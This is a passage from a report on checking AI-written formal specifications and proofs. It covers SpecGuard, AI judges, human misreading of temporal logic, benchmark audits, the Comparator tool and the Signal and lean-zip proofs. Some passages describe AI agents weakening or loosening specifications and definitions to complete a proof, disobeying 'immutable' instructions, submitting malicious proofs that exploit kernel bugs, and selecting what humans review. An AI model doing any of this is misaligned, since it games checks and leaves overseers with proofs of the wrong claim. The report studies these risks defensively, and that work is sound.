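For comparison, the team asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a direct verdict on each task and took the majority of five votes. This AI judge wrongly cleared 39.8% of the broken tasks, while SpecGuard wrongly cleared 8.1%. But the judge always gave a definite answer, so it must have detected about 60% of the conflicts, slightly more than SpecGuard did with the same model. It also raised false alarms on 2.3% of unaltered tasks, compared with SpecGuard's 6.0%. SpecGuard's advantages are that it answered "inconclusive" in 34.9% of cases, which gives a developer reason to look more closely, and that anyone can recheck its proofs.

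A valid proof could still be based on a bad translation. The team reviewed 60 of the proved conflicts and judged 52 of the formalisations faithful, two weak and six spurious. On 22 naturally occurring conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard found nine, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve. SpecGuard also assumes that the description is right. If the description is wrong and the tests are correct, it will still report a conflict but cannot identify which one to fix.

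### Translating the specification back

Someone who cannot read Lean can have a model translate a specification back into plain language and compare the result with the original request. A good translation of the two-clause specification would be "returns a number at least as large as both inputs", which the reader can see is different from "the larger of two numbers".

The translator may silently repair the error. If the input includes the function's name, `larger`, the translator may write "returns the larger number", which hides the fact that a clause is missing. Removing names and comments first makes this less likely. A translation can also be accurate and sensible but describe the wrong system. Tolmach and Klaus mention that researchers asked Claude for a specification of the consensus protocol in Etcd, a distributed database. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the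 protocol's original paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code. A translation of that specification would read as a good description of the protocol.

In 2023, Sun, Sheng, Padon and Barrett introduced Clover, an early system for checking a program, its formal annotations and its documentation against one another. Ordinary language has no exact test of equivalence, so comparisons involving documentation require judgement. Agarwal and colleagues class Clover among the methods that use a language model to make that judgement.

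### Errors that both sides share

All of these methods can miss an error if whatever they compare the specification with contains the same error. Suppose the AI that misread the bank's limit of 500 as "less than 500" also writes the tests. The tests will also treat 500 as an invalid amount, so the specification passes. Mutants with a different limit fail the proof, as they should, so they don't reveal the error. The assumptions are consistent and each amount has exactly one allowed answer, so those checks pass too. If another agent writes a second specification from the first agent's summary, it will repeat the error and the two will match.

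A check has to go back to the original request to expose the mistake. The bank could supply its own test for a withdrawal of exactly 500, another agent could read the request, or a bank employee could read a translation of the specification.

When the two agents in Maji's clinical-trial experiment shared one list of facts, the specifications rejected every mutant, but this result could not be used to tell whether the list was right. In VerusEval, 17 of the trivial specifications were equivalent to references that were trivial in the same way. The tests were not an independent check, because the team had used the references to decide which outputs were correct. The team screened all 762 references and labelled 36 as possibly defective. After it repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed to match the original reference were equivalent to the repaired one.

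### When an AI judge adds information

A language model can compare a specification directly with a request, even without tests or references. This was useful but far from sufficient when Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications. It caught 142 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong, but approved the other 49.

An AI judge's score for a specification depends on what the judge compares it with. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash score the specifications in VerusEval from 0 to 1. The average was 0.93 when it compared them with the programs they came with, and 0.78 when it compared them with the references. Verus could prove only 47% of the same specifications equivalent to their references. A judge that works out the purpose from the program will tend to approve any mistake that the program and the specification share.

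The CLEVER audit shows how well AI judges can do under favorable conditions. GPT-5.4 flagged 76 of the 81 tasks with a faulty reference or helper definition, and Kimi K2.5 flagged 62. The models had the original descriptions and specifications by a different author, and they had to explain why an equivalence proof was impossible, with an argument or a counterexample that a person could check. Asking one model for five votes, as SpecGuard's comparison did, adds neither that information nor that requirement. Voting can remove random errors, but the majority will still be wrong if the model misreads the task the same way each time.

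Even the CLEVER result does not show how many errors such judges miss, because the benchmark's developers reviewed the faults that the audit reported, which would not have included any that all three models missed.

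## How well do people judge formal specifications?

Automated checks leave some decisions to people, such as whether a specification should allow two different results. Researchers often assume people can make these decisions by reading the specification. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that described temporal logic specifications as understandable to humans. None of the papers had tested this on anyone except their authors. Siu and colleagues ran such a test, with discouraging results.

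### Judging a robot's rules

Temporal logic describes how things change over time. In signal temporal logic, F means "at some point" and G means "always", each within a time limit. Suppose a robot wins a game if it reaches a goal within 30 steps and never comes next to an opponent. One possible specification is:

```
F[0,30] (the robot is at the goal)
```

Every winning plan obeys this rule, but so does a plan that takes the robot right past an opponent. The specification guarantees a win only with a second rule:

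```
G[0,30] (no opponent is next to the robot)
```

Siu and colleagues gave 62 people 30 problems each, based on a game of capture the flag. For each specification, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed it would win, some such plans could lose, or no plan could obey it. On average, they got 45% right. Half of the specifications did guarantee a win, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 50%.

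Participants were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In real use, this habit would lead people to approve unsafe specifications.

Participants more familiar with formal methods scored only slightly higher, and the 13 who knew the subject well were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle.

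Studies that only ask people for their opinion of a specification call for caution. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. Those ratings show that the specifications looked good to trained readers, but not whether the readers would have noticed an error.

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, tested whether working through examples helps people judge specifications. Two groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a specification before they could approve it, or one losing path before they could reject it. The software also told one of these groups whether each path obeyed the specification. A control group gave answers without having to draw paths.

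| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although drawing paths took about twice as long. The overall score of 65% is not clearly better than the earlier 45%, because participants had only two possible answers and guessing would have scored 50%. Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect this time. The analysis left out eight of the 55 participants because they gave up on the task.

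Drawing winning paths may not have helped because finding three of them doesn't rule out a losing one. One participant took a better approach by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for losing paths, or having software show them.

### Misreading short formulas

Even trained people misread temporal logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining linear temporal logic in a talk and nobody in the audience noticed. They asked students and researchers who knew this logic to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

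| Participants | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |

Participants often misread "until". In this logic, "the door is locked until a guard arrives" requires a guard to arrive eventually. Half of the larger student group, nine of the 11 students who thought aloud and two of the researchers misread a formula of this kind, typically by assuming the first condition could hold forever.

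The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Without that word, a formula applies only to the starting moment. For example, the bank specification "the withdrawal is at most 500" reads naturally in English, but it is weak because it limits only the first withdrawal.

When AI writes the specification, people only have to read it, which is easier than writing one. But a 15% error rate is still high for researchers reading formulas of a few symbols. Greenman and colleagues asked only what a formula means, while Siu and colleagues asked whether everything a specification allows is acceptable, which is closer to what a safety reviewer has to decide.

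The tendency to approve may be general. Siu and colleagues reanalysed part of Greenman's data, in which participants judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. In some rounds, participants had more trouble recognising sequences that broke the formula than ones that satisfied it. Siu and colleagues also cite similar findings from experiments on Z, an older specification language. Trained computer scientists often relied on everyday habits of reasoning instead of logic, and their years of experience predicted their accuracy better than their type of training did.

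### Errors in statements written by experts

Audits of Lean benchmarks show what gets past experts who have more time. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, re-examined miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems with formal and ordinary-language versions. The two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems, and about 40% of the formal statements contained an error. The team corrected over 300 statements. These are some of the faults:

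- **Missing parentheses.** One inequality about a product became unprovable because a pair of parentheses was missing. In total, 16 problems were unprovable.
- **Half the question.** A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where both sides are equal. The formal version left out the cases.
- **A bound instead of a maximum.** One problem asks for the greatest value of an expression, which is 112. The formal version said only that the value is at most 112, so a proof did not have to show that the expression ever reaches it.
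- **Extra help.** One equation came with three added assumptions that its denominators are not zero, which spared the prover some work.

Most of the problems had become easier in translation, so a prover's score on them overstated its ability to solve the originals.

Other audits of miniF2F and of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, found different error rates. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported the share of human-written statements in each benchmark that did not match the original meaning. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) corrected ProofNet.

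| Benchmark | Audit | Faulty formal statements |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Ospanov and colleagues | About 40% |
| miniF2F | Chen and colleagues | 16.4% |
| ProofNet | *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* | 118 of 371 (32%) |
| ProofNet | Chen and colleagues | 38.5% |

The two figures for miniF2F probably differ mainly because the auditors applied different standards. An auditor who accepts a harmless extra assumption will find fewer faults than one who requires an exact match.

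Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fyan*, rechecked 300 statements that Chen's experts had labelled, half as consistent with the original and half as inconsistent. They changed 56 labels from consistent to inconsistent, overturning 37% of the approvals, and none the other way. This fits the tendency to approve, but a stricter standard would have the same effect. Zhao and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because they were evaluating their own auditing tool. Its lead over a simpler AI judge in the share of faulty statements caught grew from 5 percentage points under the old labels to 14 under the new ones.

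Expert readers still have a lot to contribute. Ospanov and colleagues compared human and AI judgements of the AI translator Herald. Its automated judge approved about 97% of the translations, while the human reviewers approved about 66%. But reading alone was not enough to clean up ProofNet. The auditors also ran an automated prover, examined its proofs for flaws they had missed in the statements, and searched for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions. They went through the whole process three times.

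### How the reading load grows

Most benchmark statements are only a few lines long. In the November post on Xena, Buzzard says that a Lean expert can usually tell easily whether a formal statement matches the original, but that some statements now depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

| Statement | Size of the proof | Definitions to read beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines | None |
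| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | No known proof | Over 10,000 lines |

The file that states the classification imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 files, so a reader first has to find the 5,600 lines that matter. Readers have this much to check because Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups or some of the concepts in the Hodge conjecture. They would have less to check if people reviewed these definitions and added them to Mathlib.

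Small risks add up over a text this long. Suppose, for illustration, that each definition takes 20 lines and has a 1% chance of containing a fault that the reader misses. The 5,600 lines would then hold 280 definitions, and the chance that all of them are sound would be about 6%.

### Does the proof vouch for the statement?

Buzzard's main reason for trusting the classification's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. How strongly the proof supports the statement depends on the theorem's form. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 sporadic groups. This claim goes in one direction, from a group being finite and simple to its being on the list.

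| Fault in the definitions | Effect on the theorem | Would a sound kernel still accept a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| A sporadic group is missing or wrongly described | False | No |
| "Simple" includes groups that are neither simple nor on the list | False | No |
| An entry on the list also admits other groups | True but weaker | Yes |
| "Simple" leaves out some simple groups | True but weaker | Yes |

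The proof is strong evidence against the faults in the top two rows but no evidence against the others. In an extreme case, someone could define "sporadic" as "simple but in none of the infinite families", which would make the theorem trivially true without showing that there are only 26 sporadic groups. Nothing suggests that Axiom's definitions are this loose. But if AI agents can edit definitions while they search for a proof, loosening one is an easy way to complete it.

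More proofs could close much of this gap. If someone proved that each sporadic definition describes exactly one group and that this group is simple, the 26 entries could not admit any extra groups. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the sporadic groups, not including the Monster, the largest, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. Using this work to check Axiom's statement would also require a proof that the two sets of definitions describe the same groups.

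Another option is to compare Axiom's statement with one that people wrote. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives a Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups without a proof. In a 2024 Zulip discussion, Johan Commelin proposed updating such work for Lean 4 and argued that people should still write the statement, even if AI eventually writes the proofs. Trying to prove the two statements equivalent would reveal a loose definition in either one, unless both had the same fault.

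Buzzard is therefore right that the proof is the best evidence available, partly because there is so little other evidence.

### From temporal logic to Lean

The accuracy figures for temporal logic do not directly apply to experts reading Lean. Most participants in the robot experiments were new to the task, and Hurley's participants spent only a few minutes on each specification. A Lean expert can take days, look up every definition and test the statement on examples. Misunderstanding the temporal operator "until" doesn't matter for a theorem about groups, but Lean has features that can also mislead readers. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero.

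Which experiments are more relevant also depends on the type of specification. A mathematician who checks a Lean theorem against a published one has a precise text to work from, so the task resembles Greenman's translations. An engineer who asks whether a specification keeps a robot or a bank account safe has to imagine everything it permits, as Siu's participants did. The robot experiments are more relevant to that kind of review, even if the specification is in Lean.

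The tendency to approve specifications is the finding most likely to carry over to other languages, because it appeared with several notations and seems to come from how people look for examples. The benchmark audits also show that people who know Lean well can miss faulty statements written in it.

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes an experiment that may provide direct evidence about Lean. Readers would answer questions about five specifications, each written both in Lean and in another formal language. Some questions would have no answer in the specification, and one specification would contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch people who answer from memory instead of reading. As of November 2026, the researchers had drafted the protocol but had not tested any readers.

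## What must a person still review?

People often approve faulty specifications, so reviewers should spend their limited time on the errors that no program can catch. The amount of reading this takes varies. A reader has to understand a one-line statement to judge what Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem establishes. Google DeepMind's recent proof about the Signal messaging protocol is half as long, but it depends on about 26,000 lines that somebody has to get right.

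### Buzzard's four questions

In the November post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about a collection of Lean code before accepting that it proves a theorem, particularly if an AI system wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

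Artificial Wasteland asked all four questions about the 26 AI-written Lean files on its website, and the results indicate which ones a machine can settle.

A machine can settle the second question completely. Two of the 26 files no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0 because newer releases had changed how some proof steps behave. Both theorems were still correct, and the site repaired the files without changing any statement. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions for repeating the checks named a version of Lean, so the results of following the others depended on which version the reader had installed.

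The third question covers gaps, added axioms and redefined symbols. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind one theorem. The newer `lake check` command lists the axioms for everything in the export, including Lean's basic library. When Artificial Wasteland ran it on a project whose only theorem used no axioms, it still listed all three standard axioms.

Rechecking the proof with other kernels gives a strong answer to the fourth question, though not a conclusive one, because two kernels can have the same flaw.

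Only the first question needs human judgement. Artificial Wasteland had AI agents compare its web pages with the Lean files in seven passes. They reported twenty possible mismatches in addition to the thirteen overstated claims that the site corrected. In most of the twenty, the file proves something exact about its own definition, while the page describes the real thing that the definition stands for. Agents can find such gaps, but a person has to decide whether the definition is close enough to the real thing. Even when the agents report no gaps, some may remain.

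### How comparator works

Running Comparator, the tool that rejected several of the false proofs of 2026, settles the third question and most of the fourth. The Lean Language Reference recommends always using it on proofs that may be malicious, such as unreviewed AI-generated ones.

The user starts with a trusted file, called the challenge, that contains the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. For `larger_correct`, the challenge would also contain the definition of `larger`, because the statement mentions it. An untrusted file, the solution, contains the same theorem with a proof. A short configuration file names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms, normally Lean's standard three. Comparator then does the following:

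1. It compiles the solution in a sandbox, because the author's tactics can run any code they like.
2. It exports the compiled result as text, so that nothing the author did to Lean's memory carries over.
3. It confirms that the theorem in the solution is the one in the challenge, including every definition that the statement uses.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, which also rules out gaps.
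5. It has Lean's kernel check the exported proof. According to the documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, users can add nanoda as a second kernel.

The third step catches tricks such as a redefined plus sign. If the challenge uses ordinary addition and the solution doesn't, the statements differ and comparator rejects the proof. But this works only if the challenge is correct, and Karazoupis's misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture was not.

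In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, one participant suggested generating the challenge automatically by collecting a theorem and its dependencies. Another replied that this would be "an easy trap" if the source was untrusted, such as an AI system, because comparator assumes that the challenge is correct. Automatic extraction would save a lot of searching in a case like the classification of finite simple groups, where the important definitions are scattered through a large library. But the extracted file should be trusted only after somebody has read it.

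The configuration needs protection too, since an author who can edit it can permit an extra axiom. Reservoir's *lean eval*, the documentation for a benchmark that uses comparator, lets the solver edit only the submission and its helper files. The solver may not edit the challenge, the configuration, the build settings or a short file that connects the submission to the challenge. *Maestro* (2026), a system of agents that write programs and proofs in Lean, tells its coding agent that the specification and theorem are "immutable". But an agent can disobey an instruction, so a system like this also needs a mechanical comparison of the specification and theorem with the originals.

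Comparator can have bugs too. An early version of its documentation, copied in ecosyste.ms' *Comparator*, warned that nobody had independently tested how well it withstood malicious input, and the Collatz disproof later got past it. Comparator is still the best available tool for this job. The maintainers of Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems rely on it to judge solutions, so they can review new problem statements carefully. They keep that review manageable by asking for problems that need at most a page or so of definitions beyond Mathlib.

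### The Signal proof

Signal's encryption protocol protects messages in the Signal app, and WhatsApp and Google Messages use versions of it. In November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the protocol's core protections down to the machine instructions. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the proofs as the first to connect a widely used cryptographic protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code that implements it.

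The proofs cover one-to-one chats in libsignal, Signal's own implementation. Two people first set up a shared secret with a handshake called PQXDH, and the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing their keys. One of the ten theorems establishes forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a key cannot use it to read earlier messages. Another establishes post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secret again after a temporary break-in.

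The work had four stages:

1. People set the security requirements, and an agent under human guidance helped turn them into Lean specifications. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 took part. Human experts reviewed every specification.
2. The specifications were combined with a formal model of AArch64, the instruction set of 64-bit ARM processors. The model defines what each instruction does to the processor's state.
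3. Separate agents, running on Gemini, wrote the proofs.
4. A gatekeeping step accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel could check it against the approved specification.

The gatekeeping step served the same purpose as comparator. At this stage, a prover that got stuck could not weaken the specification to finish its proof. The separation was still incomplete, because Gemini models worked on both the specifications and the proofs. If a model misunderstood one of Signal's security goals, the human reviewers were the main safeguard.

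The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. They then audited the result. DeepMind says, in an announcement quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), that the agents selected 1% of the codebase for a second look by a person, "a massive time savings". *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io, 2026) reports this as 1% of the proof. If so, it comes to about 65,000 lines, or two and a half times the trusted part. Letting agents choose what people see is also risky. They can help by pointing out difficult passages, but the reviewers still need to read the trusted lines that the agents did not flag.

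### Two old bugs and a list of exclusions

To test the method, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into copies of the program. According to Antipov, one made the program save an unsafe session state, and the other broke the check on a public key when two people reconnected.

The agents proved that each buggy version violated a security theorem. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the versions secure, because a prover can fail for many reasons. The theorems were in the symbolic model, which treats encryption as a sealed box that only someone with the right key can open. The team also used the computational model, where an attacker can run any efficient calculation on the actual bits, and security means the attacker has at most a tiny probability of success.

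The test shows that the specifications are strong enough to rule out two realistic mistakes. That is more than most projects can show, but two is a small number. Both bugs were already known, so they may have influenced the people and models that wrote the specifications. A harder test would use bugs that someone else chose and kept secret until the specifications were final.

The proofs leave out group chats, the Android and iOS apps, multi-device use, and side channels such as timing. They also leave out key generation, which matters because an attacker who can predict the keys can read the messages even if the proof is correct. The team assumed that the basic cryptographic operations are secure. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the computational proofs cover only attackers without a quantum computer. A separate symbolic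 proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum attacker.

The proof covers a small command-line program linked with version 0.105.4 of libsignal, which the team compiled for 64-bit ARM Linux. The results should carry over to a phone app only if the app runs the same protocol code unchanged. 9to5Mac reported in its headline that the analysis also proved WhatsApp's encryption secure, but the analysis did not cover WhatsApp's software. Antipov mentions independent research from 2026 that found differences between libsignal and the version in WhatsApp Web.

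### What reading 26,000 lines would take

A commenter on Schneier's post estimated that a paperback has about 10,000 lines and asked who would read six million lines of Lean. Nobody has to read the proof, because the kernel checks it. But a person must still review the trusted part, which by the same estimate is as long as two and a half paperbacks and far denser.

If a careful reader gets through 100 lines an hour, including time to look up definitions and try examples, one reading would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. Antipov reports that five specialists directed the agents, and the project took four weeks, so the team had about 800 working hours. One reading would have used about a third of that, and two independent readings about two thirds. This is possible, especially if other experts helped, but it would have been one of the largest parts of the project.

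No single person is likely to be qualified to review everything. A cryptographer can judge whether the definition of forward secrecy is right, but may not know what an ARM instruction does to the processor's flags. A processor specialist would know that but may be unable to judge the definition. Both need to be able to read Lean or work with someone who can.

At the error rate assumed earlier for the finite simple groups, even careful readers would overlook about 13 faults in the 26,000 lines. Many might be harmless, or might make a theorem false and so prevent the agents from proving it. But with that many faults missed, reading should not be the only safeguard.

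Tests can replace much of the human review of the processor model. An engineer can run millions of instructions on a real ARM chip and compare the results with the model's predictions. There is no comparable device for testing a definition of "secure", so people should mainly review the security definitions, using old bugs and expected consequences as additional checks.

Some of the review does not have to be repeated. A team that verifies another program for the same processor can reuse the model. When Signal releases a new version with the same security goals, the agents have to produce new proofs, but people only need to review whatever changed in the trusted lines.

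### A short statement and a borrowed computer

Much like Pollack, Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that people should check the question themselves and let "the verifier check the answer."

Fermat's Last Theorem is an ideal case for human review. Its definitions come from libraries that many experts have already examined, so any mathematician who knows Lean can judge the statement in minutes. Buzzard's second question was the harder part.

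Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code. AI-generated code could in theory delete every file on the computer, so Buzzard put it in a sandbox before trying to compile it. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he couldn't endorse the code without seeing it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, where the code compiled.

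Few people have access to a machine like that, so most readers have to rely on someone else's report that the code compiles. The company that made the claim also supplied the computer. There is no reason to suspect tampering, but an auditor would normally prefer a different computer.

An exported proof partly avoids this problem. Someone with a large computer can publish the export, and others can recheck it without trusting whoever compiled the code, as long as they confirm that it contains the right theorem.

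Miranda's rule fits the Signal proof less well, because the specification is 26,000 lines long and part of it describes a processor. Miranda says that checking a translation is "dramatically cheaper" than checking a proof. That is true of both projects, since 26,000 lines is only 0.4% of the Signal proof, but reviewing that many lines could still take weeks.

### A review list

These cases suggest the following list, with the most valuable items first.

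| What to review | Who can review it | What can happen if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level statement | Someone who knows what the users want, with help from someone who reads the formal language | A valid proof of the wrong claim |
| Every definition it uses | A specialist in the subject who reads the formal language | A familiar word, such as "secret" or "prime", means something else |
| Assumptions | Someone who knows how people will use the system | The theorem never applies, or not to real use |
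| Axioms | Anyone who recognises the standard ones, or a logician if there are others | An added axiom makes false statements provable |
| Model of the system | An engineer who knows the hardware, compiler and surrounding software | The proof is right about the model, and the real system fails |
| Build and checker versions | A competent programmer | Nobody can repeat the check, or the checker has a known bug |

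For mathematics, a reviewer can skip the fifth item. For software, it should rank above the axioms because no program can list every way a model differs from reality, whereas Lean can list all the axioms a proof uses.

The definitions come second because an error can be several levels below a correct top-level statement. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) alleges that the verified cryptography library libcrux contained such an error. The library's formal specification for part of ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers, allegedly used the wrong rounding constant. If so, verification would reject a correct program and accept one with the same wrong constant. Symbolic Software is in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, so its account may be one-sided. But anyone can check the claim by comparing the constant with the published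 standard, as a reviewer of the definitions should have done.

Someone who knows the surrounding code must review the assumptions behind a proof. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) reports 22 theorems that AI agents proved about parts of liblzma, a widely used compression library written in C. People kept control of the models and specifications, and Rocq checked the proofs. Each theorem assumes that the calling code meets the function's preconditions and that certain other functions behave as their specifications require. If a caller breaks a precondition, the theorem is still true but guarantees nothing about that call. The work also uncovered a case of undefined behaviour, meaning that the C standard places no limits on what the program may do.

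A reviewer of the model should also ask which parts of the system have no theorems. A post on kirancodes.me describes bugs that affected lean-zip, a verified compression library. One was in the ZIP header parser, which had no theorems, and another was in Lean's runtime.

The author can make this part of the review much easier by listing the known gaps. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents a way to protect the stored memory of AI agents from tampering, documents ten differences between the formal model and the real system, as well as the mistakes in the specification found during formalisation. It also gives the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, includes a report on the axioms, and states which checks rely on Lean's evaluator. An outsider could turn most of this into a checklist. However, the Lean code was available only on request until publication, so at first readers had to request it before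 they could run the check.

The build comes last because a programmer can usually fix a build problem quickly, but skipping this check can have serious consequences. In 2024, an attacker hid a backdoor in liblzma through the files and scripts used to build the released version. A proof about the ordinary C source code would not have covered the backdoor. DeepMind avoided this problem for Signal by verifying the compiled program, but someone who installs a different build does not get the same assurance. A reviewer should therefore record which program was verified. The reviewer should also record which versions of the checkers accepted the proof, because an out-of-date version of nanoda accepted the Collatz disproof.

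### Should people write the statement themselves?

Johan Commelin proposed in 2024 that people should write the statement of a major theorem even if AI writes the proof. Anthropic's Fermat project worked this way. For Signal, people set the requirements, and they approved specifications that AI had helped write.

The main advantage of writing a specification over reviewing one is that the writer has to make decisions. Someone who writes a bank's withdrawal rule has to choose between "at most 500" and "less than 500", but someone who reads a plausible draft may not notice the choice. A human author is also less likely than another AI agent to share the prover's misunderstanding.

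People are not especially good at writing specifications. The researchers whom Greenman and colleagues tested made more mistakes writing formulas than reading them, and the benchmark audits found many faults in statements written by people. Specifications written by people therefore need review too.

A gatekeeper can prevent an AI system from weakening the specification, whether a person or an AI wrote it, provided that a person approves the specification before the search for a proof begins and that any later change goes back to that person.

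A person and an AI system can each write the statement from the original request, then try to prove the two versions equivalent. This can catch both the person's slips and the model's misreadings. It is most practical for short statements, such as a theorem that fits on a page, because it takes little work.

For a project like Signal, people could reasonably write the ten top-level theorems, but probably not all the definitions behind them. They could write down what they expect from those definitions before seeing the AI's draft. A cryptographer who doesn't know Lean can list attacks that the definition of secrecy must rule out, ordinary behaviour that it must allow, and old bugs that should violate it. The agents can then translate the list into Lean and try to prove each item. Someone still has to check those translations, but each is much shorter than the specification it tests.

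## When is a checked proof evidence that a system is safe?

Reviewers can approve every line of a specification and still know little about how the system behaves in use, because it runs on real hardware, alongside unverified software, and often on untrusted input. Most of the bugs that people have found by testing verified systems were in those surroundings.

### Testing programs that already have proofs

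Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a library that compresses and decompresses files, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing less than a gigabyte of data and then decompressing the result gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how Kiran Gopinathan, who later traced the Collatz disproof to a kernel bug, had Claude attack the library in April 2026. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up if it learned that the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of more than 105 million runs, and wrote 48 files by hand based on known attacks on similar software.

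Claude found two bugs, and a 156-byte ZIP file with an enormous stated data size can trigger either one. The first is in the archive parser, which no theorem covers. The parser requests as much memory as the stated size, so a stated size of several exabytes crashes the program. The standard `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the actual size of the file.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime needs n + 24 bytes of memory. Its 64-bit numbers start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and reads the file into them, and a longer file overwrites neighbouring memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the bug, so it also put other programs at risk.

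Claude found no error in anything the theorems covered. That is encouraging, but the experiment did not test the theorems directly. Its tools detect crashes and memory faults, not wrong output. Claude did not know about the theorems and credited Lean's type system for the absence of memory faults. The round-trip theorem also covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, while an attacker would send a file made some other way.

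Verified distributed systems, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers, have had similar problems. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reported 16 bugs in three of them after more than eight months of work:

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Code that connects to the network and disk | Protocol |
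|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Verdi, for example, erased its old backup before it safely wrote the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A client could also hide extra commands inside an ordinary request. In Chapar, one check repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so the check could never fail.

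Two bugs in IronFleet together allowed its build tool to approve any program, even one that asserted False. The team had packaged the prover with incompatible libraries, which made it crash. The build tool failed to detect the crash message and reported that the program had passed.

One of Verdi's bugs was in a function generated from verified code. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, this function could use up the memory available for recursive calls on another server and crash it. The proof did not account for that memory limit.

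Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for bugs in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which the servers agree with one another, and found none. They also examined a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, where 12 of the 555 reported bugs were in the protocols. Proofs evidently help with protocols, but a perfect protocol would have prevented only about 2% of those reported bugs. About 70% were in storage and management tools. The researchers caution against comparing the totals directly, because the verified systems were small research prototypes.

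The best evidence for verification comes from CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. In 2011 researchers tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. They reported 325 bugs, 11 of which Fonseca and colleagues attribute to CompCert.

Six of CompCert's bugs made it produce wrong code. In one case, it got the comparison between −1 and 1 wrong. All six were in the front end, which processes the C source before the verified stages and had no proof at the time. Two more came from the model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a number, but the model set no limit on its size, so CompCert produced −44,432, which does not fit. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary, rejected the result. The remaining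 bugs were crashes.

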